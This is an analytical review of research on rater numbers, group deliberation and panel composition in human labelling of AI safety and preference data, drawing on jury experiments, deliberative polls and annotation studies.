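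In *Building better AI benchmarks*, their account of the study, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often needed to capture the range of opinion. An earlier study from the same line of research, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), found that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) seems to favor fewer ratings per item, since rankings of systems were more stable with one rating on each document than with two on half as many. But it tested no more than two ratings per document, and a stable ranking doesn't require knowing how opinion divides on each document.

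The original simulator treats every rating as coming from a new person. But one strict rater may judge 50 items and shift the ratings of all 50 in the same direction. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* instead resampled real people's ratings. On DICES, the smallest budget that worked for accuracy was 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per item, compared with 1,000 ratings and one rater per item in the original study.

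The new way of generating data probably accounts for more of that increase than tracking raters does. When the researchers resampled ratings without following people from one item to the next, the budget was also 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per item. Tracking mattered more for the toxicity comments, which people had rated in batches of 20. It raised the budget for accuracy on those comments from 500 to 2,500 ratings, though one rater per item was still best.

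None of these designs makes up for a missing group, however many raters each item gets. To compare several groups on each item, the developer needs enough raters from each group, which can easily mean 20 or more raters per item.

### Simulated juries that ranked cases alike

Uniform panels from different groups sometimes agree. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997), in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, asked 899 people eligible for jury service in the United States to judge cases in which a company's product had injured someone. From the individual answers, they estimated how all-White, all-Black, all-female, all-male, all-poor and all-wealthy juries, among others, would judge the companies' behaviour. The estimated rankings of the cases by severity were similar for all of these juries.

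The consensus broke down when people had to set punitive damages in dollars. People who agreed on how badly a company had behaved could still name very different sums, because a dollar scale has no upper limit and no reference point for a moderate punishment. Judgements on a scale with fixed ends were much less erratic. This inconsistency came more from the form of the answer than from who was on the jury, so changing the jury would have done little to fix it.

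The juries' agreement may be consistent with the group differences in DIVE. Sunstein and colleagues found more agreement on the order of the cases than on their scores. Groups that rank cases in the same order can still differ in how harshly they score them, so uniform panels drawn from those groups might give the same preference labels but different safety ratings.

The subject matter also differed. Sunstein and colleagues limited their conclusion to faulty products and left open whether the consensus would extend to sexual harassment or racial discrimination. DIVE used deliberately divisive images, and its ethnic pools differed most clearly over possible bias.

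The oil company Exxon funded the jury study, though the researchers state that the company is not responsible for their conclusions. The researchers simulated the juries from answers people gave separately, so the study shows the views that people from different groups bring into the jury room, before anyone has tried to change their minds.

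## Does judging in a group rather than alone change harshness and consistency?

Group discussion can change both harshness and consistency, but it doesn't always make judgements harsher or more consistent. In the largest experiment, mock juries awarded more money after discussion than their typical member had wanted beforehand. On a punishment scale with fixed ends, however, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. In another experiment, decisions reached by discussion were repeated more often than decisions made by pooling private votes. Most of this evidence comes from legal and policy questions, and there seem to be no direct experiments on safety ratings of AI outputs.

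### What should a group's verdict be compared with?

To measure the effect of discussion, a group's judgement should be compared with what the same people thought privately just before they talked. Comparing a group with one individual confuses the effect of discussion with the effect of pooling several opinions. Five members of group X who take a majority vote without talking flag the answer about the teenager's phone 84% of the time, although each alone would flag it only 70% of the time. Someone who compared a jury of these people with single raters might wrongly attribute to discussion the extra harshness and consistency that the majority vote produces here.

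For sums of money, the median of the private judgements is a better baseline than the mean. If five jurors want to award about $100,000 and the sixth wants $10 million, the mean is about $1.75 million, which is far from what any of them wants.

### Five hundred juries and two scales

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) compared juries' judgements with the median judgements of their own members. An earlier working paper on the same juries, *Are Juries Less Erratic than Individuals?* by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, describes 3,048 people eligible for jury service in Phoenix, Arizona, who formed 509 mock juries of about six people each. The researchers based part of the design on their study of simulated juries and product injuries, and Exxon again supported the research.

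The cases concerned punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Jurors recorded their own judgements before deliberating. The researchers measured judgements in dollars, which have no upper limit, and on a bounded scale of how severe the punishment should be.

Juries' dollar awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' private judgements. The researchers call this a severity shift. In the working paper, the jury's verdict was at least as high as the highest figure any member had privately proposed in 21% of cases. Some of these juries may already have had several members at the highest figure, but a jury that simply adopted its median member's figure would rarely reach it.

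After discussion, juries gave less serious misconduct lower punishment ratings than their members had given it alone, and gave moderate and very serious misconduct higher ones. The working paper also reported that discussion lowered small dollar awards, but the published version describes a general rise in awards.

Raters usually judge AI outputs on scales with fixed ends, such as 0 to 4, so the punishment scale is probably the better guide to how discussion would affect safety ratings. Whether discussion would lead to more "unsafe" labels depends partly on the developer's threshold. Suppose it raises every score above 1.5 by half a point and lowers every score below 1.5 by half a point. If scores of 2 or more count as unsafe, discussion makes the panel harsher, because some outputs become unsafe (a private median of 1.6 rises to 2.1) and none become safe. If the threshold is 1, the panel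 becomes milder, since an output at 1.2 falls to 0.7 and no output moves from safe to unsafe.

### Why did the dollar awards go up?

Sunstein and colleagues attribute the severity shift to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for higher awards persuade people more easily than arguments for lower ones. For example, a juror who wants a bigger award can say that a rich company wouldn't notice a small one, and it may be harder to think of an equally good reply.

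If arguments for harsher punishment were more persuasive in general, low ratings on the punishment scale should have risen too, but they fell. Any advantage these arguments have must therefore be specific to choosing a sum of money, or at least much stronger there.

Compromise could also raise awards even if no juror changed their mind. Suppose six jurors privately favour $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000, $500,000 and $5 million. The median is $150,000 and the mean is $975,000, so a jury that averaged its members' figures would appear to have become much more severe. But an average can't exceed the highest figure, and equals it only if all the jurors favoured the same amount. Averaging may explain part of the shift, but probably not most of the verdicts that matched or exceeded the highest figure any juror had favoured.

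A third explanation is that the dollar scale has a floor at zero and no ceiling. If discussion pushes awards towards the extremes, low awards can't fall far but high awards can grow enormously. Schkade and colleagues made this argument when they thought that small awards fell. It fits a general rise less well, because small awards should have fallen too, if only slightly. The published result therefore somewhat supports the rhetorical asymmetry over this explanation, although the lack of a ceiling probably still affects how much awards can rise.

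Discussion also made dollar awards less predictable. The researchers were mainly interested in repeatability across panels, meaning whether one group's judgement predicts another's. For example, two juries might hear the same case with median awards of $100,000 and $300,000 among their members before discussion. If only the second jury is won over by its most punitive member, they might award $120,000 and $2 million. Both juries would have become harsher, but the gap between them would have grown from $200,000 to nearly $1.9 million. Schkade and colleagues suggest asking juries for a rating on a scale with fixed ends instead of a dollar amount, which they think could make outcomes much more predictable.

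### The same jury, reconvened without knowing it

A jury might also fail to repeat its own decisions. This is hard to test, because people who recognise each other may repeat their verdict just to look consistent. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) avoided this problem by changing the pseudonyms that online jurors saw for one another, so that the same people could judge a similar case without knowing they had worked together before.

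Juries were as consistent as individuals, but pooling people's views without discussion made decisions less consistent. The researchers had expected juries to be inconsistent, because earlier research suggested that a chance remark at the start of a discussion could lead the same group to different verdicts.

JD Supra, a legal commentary website, reports that the experiment had 1,403 participants and 259 trials, and that groups discussed the cases in text chat. Groups that talked were consistent with their earlier decisions about 63% of the time, compared with about 46% for "nominal groups", whose private decisions the researchers combined without discussion.

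Pooling could make decisions less consistent, even though averaging usually cancels out noise. The reason could be that one or two changes of mind can overturn a majority vote when a panel is closely divided. If three of five raters call an answer unsafe, and each would repeat their own vote with probability 0.8, the majority verdict would repeat only 65% of the time. If all five had called the answer unsafe, the verdict would repeat 94% of the time.

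Hu and colleagues found that consensus developed partly because the initial majority's opinion hardened. In the example, this would make a panel split three to two nearly unanimous, and its verdict much harder to overturn. The panel would be more consistent, but the majority's position would have no extra support from facts or from people outside the panel.

JD Supra does not give the number of answer options or the chance rate, so it is unclear how 46% compares with chance. If there were two options, two random answers would match half the time, and 46% would be slightly worse than chance. With more options, random matches would be less likely. The second case was also only similar to the first, so some of the changed decisions may have been sensible responses to different facts.

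### Juries that agree with themselves but not with each other

Discussion made decisions more stable in one jury study and more erratic in the other, but the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues measured whether the same group decides similar cases consistently, while the Phoenix study measured whether different groups reach the same decision on the same case.

When discussion strengthens a panel's initial majority, the panel can become more consistent with itself without agreeing more often with other panels. Suppose half of the available raters think the answer about the teenager's phone is unsafe and half think it is safe. Panels of five drawn from this pool will lean each way about equally often. If discussion then makes each panel unanimous, every panel may repeat its own verdict 94% of the time, but two panels will still agree only 50% of the time. The panel's makeup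 also matters, because a group whose members lean the same way starts with a larger majority for discussion to strengthen.

The difference may also be partly due to the kind of answer the juries gave. The Phoenix juries became less predictable when answering in dollars, a scale that already made individual judgements erratic. The results of Hu and colleagues don't show whether their juries would have agreed on a sum of money.

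The difference between meeting online and in person looks less important. ABA Journal's *Jurors are as attentive, engaged during online proceedings as those in courtroom* reports nearly identical results on most measures for 24 mock juries that met in person and 30 that met virtually. Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran 36 workshops on AI in public services between July and November 2025 and randomly assigned 280 people to meet online or in person. It found no evidence that the format affected how much people's attitudes to AI changed. Nesta used the same facilitation guide throughout, so its result is weaker evidence about unmoderated chats between strangers.

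### More than a shift up or down

A newer study, *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the effect of discussion is more complicated than a uniform rise in harm ratings, which a developer could correct by subtracting a fixed amount. The study analysed two online deliberative polls, in which people answer survey questions, discuss the issues and answer again. The polls had 6,342 and 1,529 participants and together covered 32 countries. Control groups answered the surveys without a discussion.

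The researchers measured whether people kept their order relative to one another, using Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = share of pairs in the same order − share of pairs in reversed order

Suppose three raters give an answer harm scores of 20, 50 and 80. If discussion moves the scores to 30, 60 and 90, every pair of raters stays in the same order, so τ is 1. If it moves them to 60, 50 and 80, the first two raters swap places but the other two pairs keep their order, so τ is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.33.

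Discussion led to a lower rank correlation than the survey alone on 97% of opinion questions in the first poll and 93% in the second. People change some of their answers when they take a survey twice, but the control groups also took it twice, so the extra reordering probably comes from the discussion. These percentages measure how widespread the effect was, not how large it was on each question.

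If this finding carries over to preference labels and safety ratings, the strictest panel member in private may not be the strictest after discussion, so correcting for each rater's earlier habits could make the ratings worse. A panel's ratings could also keep the same mean and spread even though many members have changed their minds.

### Arguing about questions with a right answer

The case for letting raters talk is strongest when one can show that another has made a mistake. *Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2018) presents a system that pairs online workers who gave different answers and lets them argue in a chat window. Either worker can change their answer or end the discussion.

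One task was to decide whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a particular place. This is hard because the official rules are intricate. For example, a national official counts as living in her country, but a city official doesn't automatically count as living in her city. Workers learned the rules and passed a test before they began.

Chen and colleagues compared these discussions with an earlier method, in which workers read one written argument for the opposite answer and then reconsider. Discussion improved workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the earlier method. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the discussion result comes from 38 workers and 23 sentences, and the comparison group had only 12 workers.

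The other task was a word puzzle based on the board game Codenames. Workers had to find the one word related to a positive clue but to none of the negative clues. In a practice puzzle, the positive clues were "suit" and "tie", the negative clues were "corporation" and "speed", and the options were "business", "card" and "knot". "Business" goes with "suit" but also with "corporation", and a knot is a unit of speed, so the answer is "card". Twelve workers answered seven questions, and their average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

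These puzzles suit discussion unusually well. The researchers wrote each one to have a single best answer and paid workers a bonus if they ended with that answer. A worker who had overlooked the second meaning of "knot" would usually recognise the mistake once someone pointed it out. In the task about where people lived, the researchers attributed 79% of changed answers to an argument that convinced the worker and 18% to a better understanding of the rules.

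A judgement of harm may have no correct answer to check against. One rater may care more about a parent's right to know where a child is, and another about the child's privacy, without either having overlooked anything. After discussion they may agree because one gave a good reason, because one is more confident, or because both want to move on to the next item. Agreement rises in all three cases, so a higher agreement rate doesn't show which one occurred. In *Cicero*, the researchers could check whether people had moved towards the right answer. A developer who asks raters how harmful they personally find something can only measure whether their ratings became more alike.

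Some safety labelling resembles the first task. If raters have to apply a written policy, discussion can correct someone who misread a rule or missed a dangerous step in the chatbot's answer. In that case the designers can supply the correct answers, which nobody can do for raters recruited to reflect a divided public.

Discussion is expensive even where it works. Each discussion about where someone lived took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering. Chen and colleagues thought that letting workers reply at different times could lower the cost, because much of it came from paying people to wait.

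### Unsure what happened, or opposed about what matters?

Discussion is probably best saved for the items where it can help. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) propose first working out whether an item's ratings are uncertain because of ambiguity or disagreement. Ambiguity means that individual raters are unsure, often because they lack information, while disagreement means that they reach different judgements, though each may be sure of their own.

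In the locked-phone example, a rater who doesn't know whether the teenager is six hours late might find almost any harm score defensible. More context could help that rater, but it won't resolve a disagreement between two raters who know all the facts and differ about teenagers' privacy.

A single score can't separate these cases, so raters give a range of scores they find acceptable. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. To measure disagreement, Chen and Zhang calculate how much of one person's range overlaps with another's, and subtract the overlap expected if the other person had placed their range at random. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agreement between A and B from A's side is

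agreement = overlap / width of A's range − width of B's range

If A chooses a range of 0.2 to 0.4 and B chooses 0.3 to 0.7, the overlap is 0.1. Agreement is 0.1/0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 from A's side and 0.1/0.4 − 0.2 = 0.05 from B's. They agree slightly more than chance, and both are fairly unsure, with an average range width of 0.3. If A chooses 0.1 to 0.2 and B chooses 0.8 to 0.9, agreement is −0.1 from both sides, so they disagree, and both are confident because their ranges are only 0.1 wide.

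Chen and Zhang tested two remedies, context and deliberation, on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages rated for toxicity. To provide context, they showed raters example sentences for the words and, for each Wikipedia comment, the comment it replied to. For deliberation, small groups discussed their different ratings and wrote a guideline to prevent similar disagreements. Raters who had not been in the discussions then judged the items with these guidelines.

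| Remedy | Items examined | Measure | Word similarity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Most ambiguous 10% | Ambiguity | −21.4% | −25.7% |
| Guidelines from discussion | Most disputed 10% | Disagreement | −22.2% | −11.2% |

The guidelines reduced disagreement about toxicity only half as much as they reduced disagreement about word similarity. This fits the idea that discussion reduces disagreement less when people differ in their values, though two tasks are too few to establish it.

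The figures also probably overstate the benefit. The most disputed 10% is only five of the 50 items, and items with unusually high scores on a noisy measure tend to score lower the next time even if nothing has changed. Disagreement on the same items did not fall significantly among new raters who saw context instead of the guidelines, which provides a partial check. But that doesn't show that the guidelines worked significantly better than context.

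When new raters used the guidelines on every item, ambiguity and disagreement both rose slightly on average, but neither change was significant. The content of the guidelines may explain the lack of improvement. One guideline, that statements about policies rather than people aren't toxic, applies to few comments. Under another, condescending statements are likely to be toxic, but raters can still disagree about what is condescending.

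The two guidelines also affect harshness in opposite ways, because the first tells raters to let some comments pass and the second tells them to object to others. Chen and Zhang measured uncertainty, not harshness, but a rule written by a few people could shift every later label. The new raters might agree with each other more while all following one small group's view of toxicity.

### Deciding together what to judge

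Discussion can influence a label before anyone rates an answer. *CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a group procedure for choosing the qualities people should judge a chatbot on. Developers usually choose these qualities themselves, such as "helpful" and "harmless".

Participants first learn about the setting where people will use the chatbot, then talk to it freely. Each participant then works alone to label the values they notice in its answers and group similar labels. They meet only afterwards, to agree on which qualities matter most.

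The researchers tried this with MIT students and with professionals from India, who considered a chatbot for teaching history. The private labels varied widely. MIT participants described one answer about Thanksgiving as factual, dry, incomplete, racially biased and written from an American viewpoint. Both groups used the word "bias", but the Indian group emphasised religious and colonial bias, while the MIT group emphasised race and cultural framing.

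If a developer just counted these labels and put "bias" on the rating form, the two groups could give the same answer different scores because they understood the question differently. Discussion can expose this misunderstanding by making people define their terms and give examples. In one session, participants debated whether factual accuracy and citations should be one quality or two.

*CALMA* produces a list of qualities, not harm scores, so the pilot is not evidence that discussion makes raters harsher or more consistent. Its groups were also not representative. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce society's power relations and exclude marginalised people. They suggest holding smaller sessions for particular groups, or including experts who can help bring marginalised views into the discussion. Asking people to write down their labels before the meeting also helps,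 because it records opinions that might be lost once people start talking.

### When five votes are worth two

Statistical measures of agreement usually treat a panel's ratings as independent. When raters can see or hear each other, one person's mistake or strong opinion can affect everyone else's label, so five people who agree may provide much less evidence than five who reached the same answer alone.

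Suppose half of all raters would call an answer unsafe, and five raters from this pool label it in turn. The first rater decides alone. Each of the other four has a 50% chance of copying the first rater's label, and otherwise decides independently. Each later rater therefore matches the first with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

All five members agree 32% of the time (0.75⁴), compared with 6% if nobody copies. On average, two members agree 67.5% of the time instead of 50%, which raises kappa from 0 to 0.35. But copying does not make the verdict more repeatable, because a second panel recruited in the same way would still reach the opposite majority verdict half the time.

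The loss of evidence can be expressed as an effective number of raters:

effective raters = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between their votes. In this example r is 0.35, so the five votes are worth 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.35), or about 2.1 independent ones. Adding more followers would help little, since they would often copy the same first vote.

This can happen without discussion. Schkade and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Myers, which found that just seeing other people's views can push judgements further in the direction they already lean. A labelling website that shows earlier votes could therefore make ratings dependent on one another even if it has no chat window. The PKU-SafeRLHF ratings could have become dependent in much the same way, because the raters saw GPT-4's recommendation first.

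Dependence can also spread from one item to the next. In *Cicero*, workers explicitly reused a lesson from an earlier partner in 16% of the discussions that reached the right answer about where someone lived, and in 10% of those that solved the word puzzle. This is useful when the lesson is correct, but if it is a questionable view of harm, one persuasive rater can influence labels on items that rater never discussed.

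Raters who influence each other do not always judge worse. If one of five raters notices that an apparently harmless answer contains working instructions for breaking into a phone, the other four should change their votes. But the developer should count the resulting agreement as one discovery that four people accepted, not five independent discoveries.

In the Phoenix jury study, 3,048 jurors each gave a private judgement, and their juries gave 509 verdicts. The precision of the study's estimates of what juries do depends on the number of juries rather than the number of jurors. Similarly, if a developer had one panel of six people discuss 500 answers, it would have 500 verdicts from a single panel and couldn't separate the effect of discussion from that panel's peculiarities.

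Developers can keep the benefits of discussion without losing the independent evidence by recording private ratings first and storing them alongside the final verdict. They should calculate agreement from the private ratings, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* did when it settled differences by consensus. An arbitrator between red-team raters should likewise judge the output before seeing the earlier labels, so that their opinion is more independent.

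An experiment on AI safety ratings could use the same records. Each rater would score a set of outputs privately, discuss half of them with a panel, and then score all of them again. Comparing how scores changed in the two halves would separate the effect of discussion from ordinary changes of mind. Repeating this with several panels drawn in the same way would show whether discussion brings their verdicts closer together or only makes each panel more certain of its own.

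## Do like-minded groups reach different judgements from mixed groups after discussion?

Like-minded groups often become more extreme and more alike when they talk, while discussion in mixed groups has sometimes narrowed disagreement. The outcome also depends on the question and on how people exchange views. For example, politically uniform groups became more accurate on factual questions. This evidence comes from politics, mock trials and factual quizzes, so applying it to AI labels is an inference.

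### Further in the same direction

Group polarization is the tendency of people who already lean one way to lean further that way after discussing an issue together. It can happen in a single group that has no contact with an opposing group, whereas "polarization" in everyday use usually means two camps moving apart.

Suppose a lenient panel gives the answer about the teenager's phone an average harm score of 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and a harsh panel gives it 2.8. If discussion moves each panel 0.4 points further in its own direction, their averages become 0.8 and 3.2, and the gap between them grows from 1.6 points to 2.4.

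*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes two common explanations for this. One is that members hear one-sided arguments. On the lenient panel, most of the reasons people offer will favour helping the parent, and each member probably hears a few they hadn't thought of. On the harsh panel, someone may point out that a stalker could use the same method. The other is social comparison, in which people see where their peers stand and feel pressure to move further towards the side they share.

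Both explanations predict that a uniform panel will move further in the direction it already leans, whether lenient or harsh, but they imply different ways to prevent this. If one-sided arguments are the cause, giving the panel the missing arguments should help, and a panel whose members already know all the same arguments should hardly move. If the cause is that members compare themselves with each other, seeing the others' scores could be enough to move them, and keeping scores private should help.

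If discussion generally made people more punitive, both panels' judgements would move upwards. The Phoenix juries' dollar awards fit that pattern, but their punishment ratings fit group polarization. *The outrage heuristic* (Sunstein, 2024) reports that the dividing line between ratings that rose and ratings that fell was a pre-discussion median of 4 on a 0-to-8 scale.

Sunstein also reports that juries whose members roughly agreed beforehand shifted no more than juries whose members disagreed widely. A panel therefore doesn't need to be uniform to polarize. If most members of a mixed panel lean towards "harmful", discussion could still push its score up. But we can't infer much from this result about a panel split evenly between two camps, because its median would sit near the middle of the scale and discussion would have little lean to strengthen.

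### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 people in Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in like-minded groups. Some groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and the others from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

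Discussion also reduced the variety of opinion on each side. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010), a later account of the research, reports that people's views became more extreme and more alike even when they stated them anonymously, so they weren't just going along with the group in public. This doesn't rule out social comparison, because people can sincerely adopt their peers' position.

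The experiment had no mixed groups, so it can't show that liberals and conservatives would have moved less if they had talked to each other. It was also small. If each group had six members, there were only about ten separate discussions, and one persuasive speaker could have influenced everyone in a group. People may also hold views on affirmative action more firmly, and tie them more closely to their political identity, than views on whether a chatbot's answer is harmful. I expect the result to apply best to judgements of chatbot answers about politically divisive subjects.

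If raters did polarize in this way, two lenient panels might agree with each other more after discussion, because both would have moved towards the bottom of the scale. A developer who recruited only lenient raters would then get more repeatable labels, but those labels would be further from the ones harsh raters would give.

### White jurors in all-White and mixed juries

The clearest experiment comparing uniform and mixed groups varied race. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, Sommers (2006) recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them on jury duty, and ran 29 six-person mock juries. Fourteen juries were all White, and 15 had four White and two Black members. Sommers avoided juries with a single Black member because earlier research suggested that someone with no potential allies is more likely to stay quiet.

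Jurors watched a 30-minute summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Each then privately recorded a verdict, before any discussion but after seeing who else was on the jury. In the all-White juries, 50.5% of jurors voted guilty, compared with 30.7% in the mixed juries.

Most of that gap came from White jurors voting differently in mixed juries than in all-White ones. In the mixed juries, 33.8% of White jurors and 23.3% of Black jurors voted guilty. If the White jurors there had voted guilty as often as those on all-White juries, the overall rate in mixed juries would have been about 42%. Black jurors' own votes therefore account for about 8 points of the 20-point gap, and the difference in White jurors' votes accounts for about 12.

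White jurors in this experiment became more lenient just from seeing the group they would have to talk to. This complicates calculations that treat raters' votes as independent, because a rater's vote may depend on who else is on the panel. Raters who work alone online usually can't see one another, so adding members of another group to their panel probably wouldn't have this effect. It might if the developer introduced the panel members to each other or told them they would have to explain their ratings.

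The discussions differed as well:

| Average per jury | Mixed | All White |
|---|---|---|
| Length in minutes | 50.7 | 38.5 |
| Case facts discussed, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Inaccurate statements | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Race-related issues raised | 3.8 | 2.1 |

The difference in how long the juries talked was statistically significant only after Sommers accounted for how evenly each jury was split beforehand. The difference in errors is clearer, since mixed juries made fewer mistakes even though they talked for longer. Their rate of errors per minute was less than half that of the all-White juries.

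White jurors again accounted for much of the difference. Those in mixed juries each raised 5.3 new case facts on average, compared with 4.3 in all-White juries, and made 0.7 errors, compared with 1.2. They may have paid closer attention to the trial because they expected to discuss it with Black jurors. Black jurors contributed most to the discussion of race. At least one member objected to the topic of racism in all five all-White juries where it came up, but in only two of the nine mixed juries where it did.

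Sommers suggests that sitting on a mixed jury reminded White jurors to avoid prejudice. In support of this, 34.4% of jurors who first answered questions about racism voted guilty before the discussion, compared with 47.1% of those who answered neutral questions. But he accepts that White jurors may instead have wanted the others' approval. If the explanation is specific to race, a panel that mixed nurses and engineers might show none of these effects.

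Only one of the 29 juries convicted, and it was all White. One conviction is too few to compare verdicts, so the experiment shows that mixed juries started out more lenient and had more accurate discussions, but it does not show that discussion moved mixed and all-White juries in different directions.

Before discussion, the all-White juries were also more divided over the verdict than the mixed ones, with members split almost evenly between guilty and not guilty. Sharing a race did not mean they shared an opinion, whereas the Colorado groups were made up of people with the same political outlook. Similarly, a panel whose members vary in age and ethnicity could still lean heavily towards one view and become more extreme after discussion.

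### Opponents in the same room

The best-known evidence of mixed groups moving closer together comes from America in One Room, a deliberative poll that Fishkin and colleagues ran in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters discussed 47 policy proposals in randomly assigned groups of about 13. Another 844 people answered the surveys but did not join the discussions.

On 26 of the proposals, Republicans and Democrats started on opposite sides, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties had moved closer together on 22 of these, significantly on 19, according to Stanford News (2021). Answers in the control group barely changed, so the shift was probably not just due to taking the survey twice.

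The parties could move closer together even when both shifted in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 10, Republicans' support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 7.05 to 4.72, and Democrats' fell from 3.30 to 2.39. The Democrats became more extreme, but the gap narrowed from 3.75 to 2.33 because the Republicans moved further. If the parties were the same size, the overall average would have fallen by about 1.6 points, slightly more than the gap narrowed. If a safety panel behaved like this, its members would agree more, but their judgements would also become clearly harsher or more lenient overall.

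On other proposals the gap barely changed or grew slightly. Republicans and Democrats were 4.59 points apart on a Green New Deal before the discussion and 4.98 points apart afterwards, but this increase was not statistically significant.

Fishkin and colleagues designed the event to counter both causes of group polarization. Experts with opposing views checked the briefing materials, which gave participants arguments for and against each proposal. Moderators kept their own opinions to themselves and made sure the groups discussed both sides. Participants never had to agree on a position or vote in front of the group, and they gave their final answers in a confidential questionnaire.

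The effect of the mix is hard to separate from the effect of these precautions because no uniform groups received the same materials and moderation. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who only received information changed their minds little or not at all, so reading the briefing was probably not enough on its own. But a moderated group of Democrats who read the Republicans' best arguments might have moved almost as much.

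A developer could copy parts of this design cheaply. Raters could read the case for a worried parent and the case for the teenager's privacy before discussing the locked-phone answer, then score it in private afterwards. But the developer would have to decide which arguments to include, and a one-sided briefing could push every panel in the same direction.

The change may not last, either. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, reports that participants in America in One Room became more moderate in the short run but later returned to their old views. If raters do the same, labels collected just after a discussion might not match those the same raters would give a few months later.

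### Echo chambers that learned something

In *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, Becker, Porter and Centola (2019) tested whether people become less accurate when they hear only from their own party. Inverse, a news site, reports that 2,240 people took part in two online experiments. They answered factual questions on which Republicans and Democrats tend to differ, such as the unemployment rate at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. After seeing the average answer of others in their party, they could revise their answers. Answers became more accurate and the two parties agreed more, even though they had no contact with each other.

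This can happen if people who know the answer stick to it. Suppose the true rate is 5%, and three Republicans guess 5%, 9% and 13%, an average of 9%. The person who knows the answer keeps their guess and the other two move halfway towards the average, so the guesses become 5%, 9% and 11%, and the average falls to 8.3%. If three Democrats guess 1%, 3% and 5% and revise in the same way, their average rises from 3% to 3.3%. Both groups are now closer to the truth, and the gap between their averages has shrunk from 6 points to 5.

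The same process can make a group less accurate. If the Republican who guessed 13% were the stubborn one, the group's average would rise to 9.7%. This fits a later analysis of four experiments with 2,885 people, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022). It found that whether social influence makes a crowd more accurate depends on the combination of people's starting estimates and how far the network concentrates influence in a few people.

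With harm ratings, the most confident raters aren't necessarily the ones closest to a true value. Exchanging average scores might make the panel harsher if the strictest raters are also the most confident, or milder if the most lenient raters are. The results of Becker and colleagues are more relevant when raters check a fact, such as whether the instructions for unlocking the phone would work, or apply a written policy.

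Motivation could matter too. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* notes that participants in the experiments were motivated to be accurate. Becker thinks more research is needed on groups that want to stir up controversy. Paid raters probably don't want to stir up controversy, but they may care more about finishing quickly than about being right.

The form of the answers people exchange also makes a difference. In *Probabilistic social learning improves the public’s judgments of news veracity*, people judged whether news items were true and saw their peers' judgements, either as yes-or-no answers or as probabilities. The odds that someone's answer improved were 7.75 times as high when people exchanged probabilities. If one in five people improved with yes-or-no answers, for example, about two in three would improve with probabilities. Some of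 the gap may come from the format itself, since someone who goes from 60% to 80% sure that a true item is true has improved but would answer "yes" both times.

If the same applied to safety ratings, raters would learn more from seeing that a colleague is 55% sure an answer is unsafe than from the label "unsafe". Two raters at 55% and 45% would see that they almost agree, although their labels are opposites.

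### Which difference mattered?

The experiments reached different results, but they also differed in several features at once.

| Research | Groups | How people exchanged views | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schkade and colleagues | Uniform by politics | Discussion | No |
| Sommers | All White or mixed by race | Discussion without a moderator, aiming for a unanimous verdict | For case facts, but not for the verdict |
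| Fishkin and colleagues | Mixed by politics | Moderated discussion, balanced materials, private final answers | No |
| Becker and colleagues | Uniform by politics | Average answers, with no conversation | Yes |

Comparing the uniform groups in Colorado with those of Becker and colleagues shows that uniformity alone doesn't make a group more extreme. The questions Becker and colleagues used had correct answers, which probably explains much of the difference, but the lack of conversation in their study could also explain it. People who see only an average get no new arguments for their own side, and anyone already more extreme than the average has a reason to move back towards it.

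Argument quality may matter as well as which side the arguments support. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people in their online polls changed their minds partly by picking up well-reasoned arguments. Members of a mixed panel can pick up good arguments from more than one side, but only if someone makes those arguments and the others listen.

A limited search found no experiment that varied both a panel's makeup and whether its members talked, then measured preference labels or AI safety ratings. Suvarna and colleagues varied whether raters belonged to the group that a post was about, but the raters did not discuss the posts. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), hate speech raters worked through their disagreements together. The researchers say this helped the raters understand one another's perspectives, but the study did not compare uniform panels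 with mixed ones.

Researchers could test this with 600 people, less than half the number in PRISM. They could use people's private scores on one set of answers to form lenient, harsh and mixed panels of five. Half the panels of each kind would discuss a second set of answers, and the other half would score it twice without talking. There would be 20 panels in each of the six conditions.

The experiment needs the panels that don't talk because people chosen for extreme scores on the first set will tend to score closer to the average on the second, which could hide real polarization. Researchers could test the two explanations by adding panels that exchange only scores and panels that exchange only written reasons. If members of the harsh panels become harsher after seeing only each other's scores, one-sided arguments can't be the whole explanation.

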